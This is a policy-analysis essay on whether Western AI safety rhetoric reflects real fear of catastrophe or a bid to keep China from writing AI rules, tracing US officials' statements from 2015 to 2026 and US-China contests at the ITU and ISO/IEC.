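Whether a Western government tries to include China is some evidence of its motive. Rules against catastrophe work badly if a leading AI power stays outside them, since a pathogen designed with a Chinese model would spread as easily as one designed with an American model. A government that wanted only to write the rules would find the drafting easier without China. But it might still invite China to make the rules look legitimate, while settling the text elsewhere. Exclusion is ambiguous too, because a frightened government may expect a small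 group to reach agreement faster and admit others later.

A requirement to check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon addresses a catastrophic hazard, while a requirement that AI reflect democratic values does not. But governments choose how to describe their rules. Yoder argues that states seeking to reassure others have an incentive to attribute their unfriendly acts to whichever motive will cause the least alarm. China's claims in the South China Sea, for example, could be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States would mind some of these much more than others. Similarly, a government that wanted to hold back a competitor would prefer to talk about bioweapons than about market share. A rule's requirements are therefore better evidence of its motive than its preamble is. But even a government that really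 fears bioweapons will pass laws about privacy and trade, so those laws are not evidence that the fear is insincere.

One way to distinguish the two motives is to ask whether a policy would still make sense if China had no AI industry. Testing American models for help with bioweapons would, because a terrorist could misuse an American model. Limits on selling advanced chips to China would lose most of their purpose. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain reasoned similarly in January 1939, when Mussolini told him that Hitler was rearming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more weapons for.

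Chamberlain was right to be suspicious, but Jervis warned in 1978 that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. Motives are even harder to infer with AI, because a race between two countries could itself cause a catastrophe if each neglected safety to stay ahead. Somebody who feared that outcome might therefore support a rule aimed at China. If a rule makes sense only because China has an AI industry, that is good evidence that the people who wrote it had China in mind, but much weaker evidence that they were only pretending to fear a catastrophe.

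A warning is more convincing when a government repeats it during an investment boom or despite complaints from its own companies. But if a new administration drops the subject, that reveals little about whether its predecessor was sincere, because elections bring in people with different opinions. Officials may also repeat a warning for bureaucratic reasons. Jervis noted in 1968 that the CIA would lose its special place in government if officials decided that espionage no longer mattered much, and that the agency interpreted information in ways that stressed the need for its methods. The staff of an AI safety institute have a similar interest in stressing the danger they study, although many may have taken the job because they were already worried.

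Few insincere governments would risk letting foreign inspectors verify how their companies train large models. Allowing inspections would also move a government away from cheap talk and towards verifiable disclosure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places at opposite extremes. Under verifiable disclosure, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. However, governments may accept inspections that they expect to evade or that would restrict the rival more. Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is a credible sign of good intentions only if it favours the other side. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because inspectors might steal model designs or military secrets.

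Observers can ask the same questions about China's proposals, with the United States as the rival.

### An example with numbers

A test result matters only if it is more probable under one explanation than the other. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a Western government's safety talk only serves other aims and that its concern is real, though it has other aims too. One of the government's ministers then gives a speech about writing the rules for AI. The observer thinks such a speech had a 90 per cent chance of happening under the first explanation and an 80 per cent chance under the second, because most governments would like to write the rules in any case. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, so the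 probability that the safety talk only serves other aims rises from 50 to about 53 per cent.

Next the government invites China to a safety summit despite objections at home, as Britain did before the Bletchley meeting in 2023. The observer puts the probability of this at 0.2 if safety talk is only an instrument and at 0.6 if the concern is real. The likelihood ratio is one third, so the odds that safety talk is only an instrument fall to 0.375 to 1, a probability of about 27 per cent. The invitation has a much larger effect than the speech because it is three times as likely under one explanation as under the other.

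Other observers could reach different answers from the same two events:

| Starting belief that safety talk is only an instrument | Probability of the invitation if that belief is true | Belief after the speech and the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 27% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 77% |

The middle row might describe someone who read the 2023 Shanghai report by Lu Chuanying and colleagues and believed that Britain was using the summit to bring an international AI regulator to London. On that view, a scheming host would also have wanted China there, so the invitation is weak evidence of sincerity. This reader and the first observer disagree about how a scheming government would behave, and they could usefully argue about that.

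The observer in the last row starts out very suspicious and remains suspicious after hearing of the invitation. Jervis did not think it necessarily irrational to interpret new information in the light of existing beliefs, since no sensible person abandons a well-supported theory over one awkward fact. But the invitation should still make this observer less suspicious. Anyone who becomes more suspicious must think a schemer was more likely to send it than a truly frightened government was, and should be able to explain why.

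### Mixed motives and divided governments

The second explanation includes the words "beside other aims" because no government acts from fear of catastrophe alone. Safety proposals often state several aims openly. For example, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article on an American economics blog, recommends technology for verifying international agreements. It also recommends extending the American lead over China, partly to gain time to manage the risks.

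When a state has mixed motives, it is easier to establish that it has a concern than to find out how much that concern matters to it. Yoder compares the problem to an equation with two unknowns, because observers know neither what a state wants on each issue nor which issue matters most to it. The best evidence comes from decisions in which the state's aims conflict. Ding Di predicts that Washington will choose advantage over safety in such cases.

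People within a state also have different motives. Jervis found that governments tend to see others as more centralised and coordinated than they are. In 1918, for example, the Allied governments wrongly believed that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had mostly spoken to the foreign minister, who belonged to a minority that favoured doing so.

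With AI, companies add to the confusion. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The six tests therefore work best on a named person, company or agency at a particular time.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each new observation adds information. Suppose the observer in the example hears ten speeches about writing the rules and multiplies by 1.125 for each one. The probability that safety talk is only an instrument rises from 50 to 76 per cent, although each speech was almost as likely under the other explanation. If ten officials were using the same talking points, the first speech made the other nine predictable under both explanations, so the probability should have risen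 only to about 53 per cent.

People who believe that Western fears are sincere can make the same mistake by counting a summit host's invitation to China, China's attendance and its signature on the final declaration as three separate pieces of evidence about the host's motives. A host that invites China probably also wants it to come and sign, so the attendance and signature add little to the evidence from the invitation.

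## What US and allied officials have said about writing the rules

American officials have said publicly for more than a decade that they want to write the rules, often naming China as the rival. Such speeches are direct evidence of what a government wants, but only weak evidence of whether it fears catastrophe.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Who should write the rules | Who should not | Dangers named |
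|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2015 | Barack Obama, on a Pacific trade deal | The United States | "Countries like China" | Lost jobs and exports, low labour and environmental standards |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, final report | A coalition of like-minded countries | Authoritarian rivals, especially China | Repression, dependence on Chinese technology, lost market share |
| July 2021 | Gina Raimondo, the commission's summit | The United States and its allies | China | Threats to privacy, human rights and intellectual property |
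| July 2021 | Jake Sullivan, same summit | Democracies | Autocracies | Surveillance, disinformation, coercion through supply chains |
| July 2021 | Antony Blinken, same summit | The United States and its partners | Authoritarian governments | Repression, military escalation, accidents |
| June 2023 | Chuck Schumer, speech in Washington | The United States | The Chinese Communist Party | Election fakes, job losses, inability to manage AI |
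| July 2023 | Blinken and Raimondo, joint article | The United States, with partners who hold democratic values | Nobody named | Bioweapons, cyberattacks, bias, false information |
| Nov 2023 | Kamala Harris, speech in London | The United States, with allies and partners | Nobody named | Cyberattacks, manipulation |
| Jan 2024 | Raimondo, on the US-EU technology council | The United States and the EU | China and other autocracies | Threats to national security |
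| Mar 2024 | Blinken, Summit for Democracy | Democracies | Nobody named | Surveillance, harassment of dissidents, disinformation |
| May 2024 | Raimondo, statement for the Seoul AI summit | Societies that uphold human rights, safety and trust | Nobody named | "Very real dangers", not specified |
| Nov 2024 | Raimondo, AI safety meeting in San Francisco | Governments together, and AI companies | Nobody named | Extinction, bioterrorism, mass unemployment |
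| Nov 2024 | Schumer, recorded message to the same meeting | The United States and its allies | The Chinese Communist Party | None in the reported remark |
| July 2025 | Trump administration, AI Action Plan | The United States | China and other authoritarian states | Heavy regulation, security risks from advanced models, biological threats |
| Sept 2025 | Michael Kratsios, UN Security Council | Sovereign nations | International bodies | Overregulation, tyranny, military instability |

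Nine of these 15 entries come from four members of the Biden administration, so together the entries are much weaker evidence than 15 independent statements would be. They are more useful for showing change over time, especially in the last column.

### An ambition older than the safety debate

In October 2015 the United States and 11 other countries finished negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that did not include China. "We can't let countries like China write the rules of the global economy," Obama said in the White House's *Statement by the President on the Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2015). *The TPP would let America, not China, lead the way*, also by Obama, used the phrase "the rules of the road", which Raimondo and Schumer later applied to AI. Obama argued for the deal mainly on commercial grounds, saying it would remove more than 18,000 foreign taxes on American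 goods and hold competitors to higher labour standards.

Neither Obama nor the first officials who applied the idea to AI based their case for America writing the rules on a fear of dangerous machines. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, published its final report in 2021. Its chapter *A Favorable International Technology Order* divided the "authoritarian challenge" into five parts. Western companies were facing more competition, and China was gaining leverage over countries that used its infrastructure. Digital tools could strengthen repressive governments, and could tempt democratic ones to misuse the same tools. The fifth part was a threat to the unity of democratic allies, whom the commissioners valued as a bloc able to shape global norms and standards.

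The commissioners proposed a coalition of "like-minded" countries, a diplomatic term for states said to share democratic values. Its members would agree on standards, coordinate export controls and offer alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure. The chapter is good evidence for the containment reading's first claim, that the West wants to write the rules. It also partly supports the claims about exclusion and slowing China, since the commissioners wanted export controls to preserve American and allied technical advantages. But the five parts of the challenge did not include AI accidents or loss of control.

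At the commission's summit in July 2021, Raimondo said that the United States couldn't let China write the rules. She added, "We need to run faster," Fromer and Xu Klein reported. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*, Sullivan (2021) said that the administration was working with allies so that democracies, rather than autocracies, would "get traction and drive outcomes" in international standards organisations. China already belonged to the main ones, and Sullivan wanted its proposals to lose but did not propose expelling it. Most of the statements in the table are similarly unclear about whether China would still have a say in rules it did not write.

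Blinken, then Secretary of State, wanted America and its partners to remain the world's "standard setters", according to ShareAmerica, a State Department publication. But Peterson (2021), in *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy*, also reported that Blinken wanted the world to share an understanding of responsible military AI, as it had for nuclear weapons, to prevent "escalation or unintended incidents". Such rules would do little good unless America's rivals accepted them too.

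Allied officials at the summit mostly agreed with the Americans. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, quoted the EU's ambassador to Washington, Stavros Lambrinidis, who said the allies must "set those standards, or someone is going to set them if we don't". NATO's deputy secretary general, Mircea Geoana, called for working with "like-minded partners who share our values". Chinese commentators heard a message of containment. In South Korea, an American ally, Asia Business Daily's *US Says "Democracy Is Under Threat" at New Technology Meeting* also described the event in its headline as a meeting to contain China.

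### Catastrophe enters the speeches

By the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, American politicians were talking about much larger dangers. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer warned that people might be unable to manage AI at all and promised an expert forum on "doomsday scenarios". He also said in the speech that the Chinese Communist Party could "set the rules of the game for AI".

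Schumer presented doomsday risks and the prospect of China writing the rules as separate problems. His warning about China came in a passage on protecting democracy that also mentioned fabricated campaign videos. *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums* describes Senate forums that December that covered doomsday risks in the morning and national security, including the risk of falling behind China, in the afternoon. A politician using doomsday as a pretext for keeping China from writing the rules would probably have tied the two together, for instance by arguing that Chinese rules would lead to disaster.

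In June 2023 British prime minister Rishi Sunak made a more explicit bid to lead on safety, telling a technology conference in London that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. This is better evidence of British ambition than the remark about joint leadership with America that Lu Chuanying and colleagues cited in their Shanghai report. But Sunak's bid did not depend on excluding China, which he invited to the Bletchley summit that autumn.

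A month later, Blinken and Raimondo listed bioweapons and cyberattacks among AI's hazards in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. They argued that America had the "ability and responsibility to lead" on governance because it was home to many of the leading companies. Under their plan, the G7 group of rich democracies would develop a code of conduct and common principles, guided by "democratic values and those who embrace them". A wider group of governments would discuss longer-term risks, and developing countries and the UN would also take part. The plan resembles the core and outer circles that Gao Longxu predicted in 2024, but Gao expected the outer circle to face tighter checks on technology, which Blinken and Raimondo did not propose in the article.

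Vice President Harris spoke in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. The Washington Times (2023) reported that she promised to work with allies and partners to apply existing international rules to AI and "create new rules and norms". She also announced an American AI safety institute to develop standards for testing models.

Raimondo was more explicit about the rivalry with China in January 2024, when she appeared with Margrethe Vestager, a senior European Commission official, after a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. Raimondo said that if America and Europe did not show up to set standards for AI, "China will, [and] autocracies will". According to the Atlantic Council, which hosted the event, Vestager complained that "nonmarket players or Chinese players" already dominated technology standard-setting. Raimondo also admitted that Congress would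 take some time to pass an AI law, but she saw an advantage in this because governments could coordinate on AI from the start, instead of writing their own rules first and then struggling to reconcile them, as they usually do.

At the Summit for Democracy in South Korea in March 2024, Blinken said that democracies had to lead in AI innovation so that they could lead in setting "the norms, the standards, the rules". VOA's *Promoting the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* also quoted his warning about governments that used facial recognition to watch their own citizens. Because Blinken presented a technological lead as partly a means of setting the rules, Chinese readers have a reason to link the claim about writing the rules with the claim about slowing China, although a country can also lead by speeding up its own progress.

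### Two sentences for safety meetings

A statement Raimondo issued in May 2024, when the AI Seoul Summit opened, links AI safety to writing the rules more directly than any of these speeches. She was announcing a strategy for the American safety institute and plans for an international network of such bodies. She said that safety fostered innovation, so America had to get it right together with its partners, to ensure that the rules of the road on AI were "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". The full sentence is in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

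This is good evidence for part of the fourth claim, that the West uses safety talk to write the rules. Raimondo said that one purpose of safety cooperation was to determine who writes the rules. She also made safety one of the qualifications for writing them, so whoever defines safety helps decide who qualifies. She did not name China, but few people in Washington would have said that its government upholds human rights.

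However, the sentence does not show that safety was a pretext. The institute's strategy dealt with poor testing methods and the lack of standard ways to measure the most advanced models. American models would need better tests even if China had no AI industry.

Raimondo used the phrase "rules of the road" loosely. She had earlier used safety and trust to describe those writing the rules, but Claims Journal (2024) quoted her that September as wanting the rules themselves to be "underpinned by safety, security, and trust". In November, at the safety network's first meeting, in San Francisco, she told the audience that they and the city's companies would write the rules of the road.

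In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo said that some experts feared AI could cause human extinction. She warned against developing it as fast as possible and argued that companies should not release a system that governments could not certify as safe. She did not mention China. A politician who cared only about beating China would have little reason to say this to American companies. But she risked little by saying it, because the institute could not block a release, its tests were voluntary, and she had two months left in office.

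Schumer, one of the most powerful politicians in America, told the same safety meeting in a recorded message that America and its allies must "ensure the Chinese Communist Party does not write the rules of the road" on AI. Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration* carried the remark, and Time reported it alongside the observation that China was notably absent from the network. Chinese readers could reasonably connect his remark to China's absence from the meeting.

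But Schumer did not run the institute or choose the network's members. In a joint statement, the members promised a common technical understanding of AI's risks, and they published test results for American models, including Meta's Llama 3. Earlier that week, the American and British institutes had reported that the safeguards on a new model from Anthropic could be "routinely circumvented". If the network existed only to promote American technology, its members would have had little reason to publish that finding. The message shows that Schumer saw the network as useful against China, but it is much weaker evidence of the motives of the people who did its work.

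### The change under Trump

The second Trump administration still wanted to set the rules but dropped much of the language about catastrophe. On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose third part covers diplomacy and security. *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (Mok, 2025) quotes the main passages. The administration objected to "burdensome regulations" and to vague codes of conduct that promoted "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It wanted the United States to use its position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to press for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". One listed action was to counter Chinese influence in those bodies.

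The same part of the plan still covers biosecurity and national security risks from the most advanced models, but it drops the idea that governments should negotiate common safeguards. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the alternative as setting standards in practice by exporting the American AI stack, meaning the chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications that an AI service needs. A foreign hospital that runs on an American system works within limits that an American company has set, whether or not the hospital's government has signed an agreement.

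The UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025. The United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, an automatic transcript, shows how far the American position had moved. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, said that AI must remain under human control, warned that terrorists could misuse it, and wanted the UN to play a central role in governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, spoke next and listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said endangered progress. He said the administration's goal was to make American AI "a global gold standard".

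Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* also quotes this passage. CSIS found that the United States was alone in its opposition at the UN that week. It had endorsed AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in Trump's first term, and had signed the Bletchley Declaration and sponsored a UN resolution on AI under Biden. Axios (2025) noted that the United States might now stand outside any global agreement on handling an AI disaster.

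The administration hardened its position over the following months. In its December 2025 National Security Strategy, it said it wanted American technology and standards to drive the world forward, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Kratsios again rejected global AI governance at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 and warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

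Some concern about safety returned in May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America and China would establish some kind of AI safety protocol. According to Axios, he said this was possible only because America was ahead. His explanation fits Ding Di's description of safety cooperation as an appendage to competition, but he was speaking on American television and may have wanted to avoid looking soft on China.

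### What the drop in safety language implies

US officials wanted to write the rules before they began talking about catastrophe, and they still wanted to after much of that talk had ended. Obama applied this aim to trade, Raimondo and Sullivan to privacy and surveillance, and the Trump administration to exports and American values. The ambition therefore does not depend on safety talk. If safety had been the main means of gaining rule-setting power, a government that still wanted that power should have been reluctant to drop the safety argument. Kratsios instead treated fear of existential risk as an obstacle to American success.

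A defender of the containment reading could reply that governments change their methods. Biden's officials may have found safety useful for bringing allies together, while Trump's preferred to sell technology. The speeches don't rule this out, and Raimondo's Seoul statement gives it some support. But this claim covers only some officials in 2023 and 2024, for whom safety was one means among several, while Chinese commentators usually make a broader claim about "the West" in general.

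Raimondo and Schumer also stated their aim in front of reporters, which is a problem for the idea that safety was a pretext, since people normally use a pretext to hide an aim. They might still have wanted safety language for countries that disliked taking sides, because a government in Nairobi or Jakarta may find it easier to join a testing network than an alliance against China. If so, Schumer's message to the San Francisco meeting was a blunder, because Kenya was one of the members.

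The drop is weak evidence about whether the earlier fear was sincere, because different people were in office by then. But Kratsios's speech shows that an American official can want to set the rules without fearing catastrophe.

### Ordinary ambition and home audiences

American officials can also defend the ambition as normal. Senator Mark Warner argued at the 2021 summit that standards often carry the values of the society that writes them, so a government that cares about privacy has reason to take part. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* compares the American plan of July 2025 with one that China released three days later, and its introduction describes both countries as competing to set the rules for AI. One contributor, Trisha Ray, thought Beijing was borrowing from an American playbook that it had long criticised.

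This defence works well for the first claim, since wanting to write rules is not sinister in itself. It is weaker for statements about who should not write them, because a country can seek a large share of influence without trying to minimise a particular rival's. American officials need a further argument to justify minimising China's influence. The one they gave in 2021 was about Chinese repression, including the use of facial recognition against the Uyghur minority, and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

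Speeches to home audiences also tend to exaggerate the rivalry. In a 2015 weekly address (govinfo, 2015), Obama connected Chinese rule-writing with outsourced American jobs because he needed Congress and the public to accept a trade deal. Schumer used China in a similar way on 31 October 2023, when he told reporters that America would fall behind without more public spending on AI. Naming China can win votes from both parties. The 2021 commission's report is better evidence of what policymakers believed, because the commission was advising the government rather than campaigning. Chinese scholars' briefings are likewise better evidence than diplomats' slogans.

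Stated aims can also be poor guides to policy. Kenton Thibaut, another contributor to the Atlantic Council's comparison, pointed out that the Trump administration wanted to counter China in international bodies while the State Department faced deep staff cuts that threatened the expertise and relationships needed to do so. The trade agreement is a clearer example. Trump withdrew the United States from it in January 2017, before it took effect. The other 11 countries kept most of the text, and China applied to join in September 2021.

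## The contest over AI standards at the ITU and ISO/IEC

The United States and China were already competing in standards organisations when Jake Sullivan said in 2021 that democracies should drive outcomes there. The two bodies that matter most for AI are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and a joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC. Both countries belong to both bodies and compete in them by submitting proposals, filling posts and voting. Their conduct there is better evidence of their aims than their speeches, because it takes years of engineers' time.

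### How the ITU makes a standard

The ITU began in 1865 as a union for coordinating telegraph lines and now has 194 member states. Only governments can vote, but companies and research bodies can join as "sector members" and submit proposals. More than 150 Chinese organisations belong, and nearly 1,000 Chinese experts a year take part in ITU meetings and activities, according to *中国代表团在国际电联2026年全权代表大会期间举行招待会* (2026), a notice from China's industry ministry (MIIT) about a reception it gave for other delegations.

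A standard starts as a written contribution to one of the ITU's study groups, which are standing committees of experts on subjects such as multimedia or future networks. If the group takes up the topic, it appoints an editor, and delegates argue over successive drafts, often for about two years. A text that the group considers purely technical then goes out for a four-week "last call". If nobody raises a substantive objection, the ITU publishes it as a Recommendation, its name for a standard. A text that affects regulation or public policy takes a slower route, in which the ITU consults every member state and a single government can block approval at the final meeting. Supporters of a proposal therefore gain by presenting it as technical.

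Two conferences, each normally held every four years, rank above the study groups. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly sets the groups' programme. The Plenipotentiary Conference elects the ITU's leaders, approves its budget and decides the scope of the agency's work. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains that companies and campaigners may attend the Plenipotentiary only as observers, and proposals come mainly from regional groups of governments and individual member states.

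### How ISO and the IEC make one

The members of ISO and the IEC, which are not part of the UN, are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the Standardization Administration of China. In 2017 ISO and the IEC set up a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42.

A national body usually proposes a new project. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and at least five of them promise to supply experts. Those experts form a working group and write the drafts, in principle as individuals, although their employers usually pay for their time. All the national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on the resulting draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process takes about three years.

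Each country has one vote, however many experts it sends. In a ballot with 40 votes, 11 votes against are enough to defeat a draft. European Union countries could supply those votes if they voted together, while China or the United States would need ten allies.

ANSI has held SC 42's secretariat since the committee began. The secretariat arranges the meetings, documents and ballots, which gives it some influence over the pace of work, though ISO's rules require it to be neutral. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its first chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, when he took the post. He was still chair in 2025. An American secretariat working with a chair from Huawei is hard to reconcile with the claim that the West wants to keep China out of rule-making, at least in this committee at that time.

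### How a voluntary standard gains force

ITU Recommendations and ISO standards are voluntary, but a city buying cameras can require bidders to meet one. Governments with few engineers often copy international standards into national policy because writing their own would be expensive.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally requires members to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards. A country that wants different rules may have to explain why the international standard was ineffective or inappropriate. A company that follows a standard officially recognised under the EU's AI Act is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, and European standards committees adopt some of their texts from SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI.

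Patents are another reason to take part. If a standard cannot work without a patented invention, everyone who uses the standard needs a licence. The owner normally promises to license on fair and reasonable terms, but the fees can still be large, as they have been for the American chip designer Qualcomm in mobile phones. This incentive is strongest in telecommunications, where devices must use the same signals to connect, and weaker for a standard on how companies should manage AI risks, which contains little that anyone could patent.

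### Cameras and a new internet protocol

In December 2019, the *Financial Times* reported on leaked ITU documents in which Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, proposed standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Critics said the drafts went beyond technical specifications by describing how the data could be used. Article 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, complained that hardly any specialists in human rights or data protection attended the meetings. Two months earlier, the US government had put Dahua on a trade blacklist over its part in the surveillance of Uyghurs.

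The ITU kept publishing Recommendations on video surveillance despite the criticism. The critics objected mainly on human rights grounds. Their objection would have applied equally to an American company that proposed the same text, and it had nothing to do with AI escaping human control. Western camera makers also had a commercial reason to dislike standards written around Chinese products, but they had largely left the drafting to their competitors.

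The second dispute was over "New IP", a possible replacement for the protocol that carries data across the internet. Huawei and Chinese state organisations asked the ITU to begin work on it in September 2019. Huawei's engineers argued that the existing design would work poorly for holographic calls, remote surgery and other uses where delay is unacceptable. They proposed networks that could guarantee when data would arrive, and more flexible addresses.

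Opponents of New IP feared that it would make it easier for a state-controlled operator to identify users and cut off any address it chose. Several Western governments objected, as did the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body of engineers that maintains the current protocols. The IETF replied in March 2020 that it saw no need for a new protocol because the existing ones could evolve. It also had an interest in the outcome, since the proposal would have moved part of its work to the ITU, where only governments vote. New IP never won consensus in the ITU's study groups, and the ITU's standardization assembly did not adopt it in 2022.

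The argument has outlasted the proposal. The Internet Society, which helps to fund the IETF, warned before the 2026 Plenipotentiary against "alternative network models" that would centralise control over routing and addressing in the ITU. It also opposed rules that would make websites pay network operators for traffic, an idea popular with European telecommunications companies. It objects to the ITU running the internet, whichever country proposes it.

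### The Western response

The American government first responded with studies and strategies. In January 2021 Congress passed a defence law directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to arrange a study of China's influence on international standards for emerging technologies. In May 2023 the White House published a national standards strategy for these technologies, including AI. In it, the White House accused America's "strategic competitors" of using standards to serve military-industrial and autocratic aims, and promised more research money, more American participation and more training. Private companies would still do most of the work, as they always had in the United States.

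In July 2024, NIST published a plan for global engagement on AI standards. Its most urgent topics included shared terminology, testing methods, ways to show where digital content came from, risk management, security and privacy. Companies would need most of these standards even if China had no AI industry, so the plan is poor evidence that US work on standards is meant to contain China. It is also poor evidence that the work is driven by fear of catastrophe, since none of these topics is specific to mass harm.

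In 2022 the European Union limited foreign influence more directly. It changed its law so that only national bodies from the EU and its close partners could take the main decisions on standards requested by the European Commission. One purpose was to stop large foreign companies from outvoting Europeans in a regional telecommunications body. The change reduced Huawei's influence, but it also applied to American companies.

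After Washington put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019, some American engineers stopped taking part in standards meetings that the company attended, because they were unsure whether they could legally share technical information there. In June 2020, the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing them to share it. Washington needed this exception to keep its influence in these bodies, and probably would not have made it if its main aim there had been to exclude China.

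The Trump administration continued the American effort to shape global AI standards, but for a different purpose. In June 2025 it turned the American AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The AI Action Plan, published a month later, called for countering Chinese influence in standards bodies. The administration withdrew from dozens of international organisations in January 2026 but stayed in the ITU. The Associated Press reported that officials wanted to build American influence in UN agencies where they were competing with China over standards.

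### Two elections

The secretary-general of the ITU has a large say in its staffing and priorities but cannot approve standards. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer, held the post from 2015 to 2022. In September 2022 the member states met in Bucharest to choose his successor. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who ran the ITU's development bureau, stood against Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister of communications who had also worked for Huawei.

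Many people described the vote as a choice between two ways of governing the internet. The year before, Russia and China had issued a joint statement calling for the ITU to play a stronger role. The United States and its allies preferred the existing arrangement, in which companies, engineers and campaigners share decisions with governments. USCIB, an association of American companies that trade abroad, actively supported Bogdan-Martin, who won by 139 votes to 25.

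It is hard to infer governments' views of China from that result. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, which gave many governments a reason to vote against any Russian candidate. The ballot was secret, so China's own vote is unknown.

In November 2026 Bogdan-Martin won a second term at the next Plenipotentiary, in Doha, with 164 of the 173 votes cast (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). She ran unopposed, so the margin is little evidence of the balance between Washington and Beijing. She spoke at the Chinese delegation's reception that week and thanked China for supporting the ITU's work. Zhao was there too, as an adviser to the head of the Chinese delegation.

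In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) argues that the elections left democracies in control of the agency. The other four top posts went to candidates from Japan, France, Estonia and Bahrain, although few people would call Bahrain a democracy. Alexander, who managed internet policy as an American official, also thinks the United States has largely prevailed over Russia and China on who governs the internet, and that the open battles are fading.

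China did reasonably well in the other votes. It kept its seat on the 48-member Council, which oversees the ITU between conferences, and its candidate Cheng Jianjun kept his on the Radio Regulations Board, which helps to settle disputes over frequencies and satellites. Xinhua reported that Cheng is due to chair the board in 2027. The United States also won seats on both bodies, while Russia won a seat on neither. The difference between China's results and Russia's suggests that Western governments either did not want to shut out every rival or were unable to.

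China had already beaten the United States in a vote on where to hold the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference, at which governments revise the treaty on radio frequencies. In 2025 China offered to host it and to pay for delegates from the least developed countries, while the United States proposed holding it in the United States or Geneva. The ITU Council chose Shanghai, according to Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy.

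### AI at the Doha conference

The dispute over AI in Doha centred on Resolution 214, which governs the ITU's work on the subject. The United States had helped to write it in 2022, when the conference in Bucharest combined drafts from American, Canadian and European governments.

ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022) is cautious, telling the agency to continue its work on "AI related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) within its existing mandate. One of the main aims is to make networks more efficient. The resolution also notes that other organisations are developing principles and standards for AI, including UNESCO, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the parent committee of SC 42. China belongs to UNESCO and takes part in SC 42, but is not a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership.

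By keeping the ITU's role narrow, Western governments left more of the political questions to groups that do not include China, which gives some support to Chinese suspicion. But they had resisted a larger role for the ITU long before AI was the issue. In 2012, more than 50 countries, including the United States and European countries, rejected treaty changes that would have given the agency control over the internet, according to CEPA's *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*. The wish to limit the ITU's role also explains why the 2022 text contained no plan for AI.

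The American position had hardened by 2026. In September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that the technology was now officially called "super intelligence". Borenstein (2026) noted in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the leaders who spoke after Trump still called it AI. Trump also mocked people who said AI was going to kill everyone.

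The American delegation took the same policy to Doha. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, the United States proposed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout Resolution 214, delete references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supported AI governance, regulation or ethics. The five rival proposals came from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and from China jointly with India and Viet Nam. Anthony Rutkowski, the consultant who wrote the article, described these five as modest and wanted to keep the resolution.

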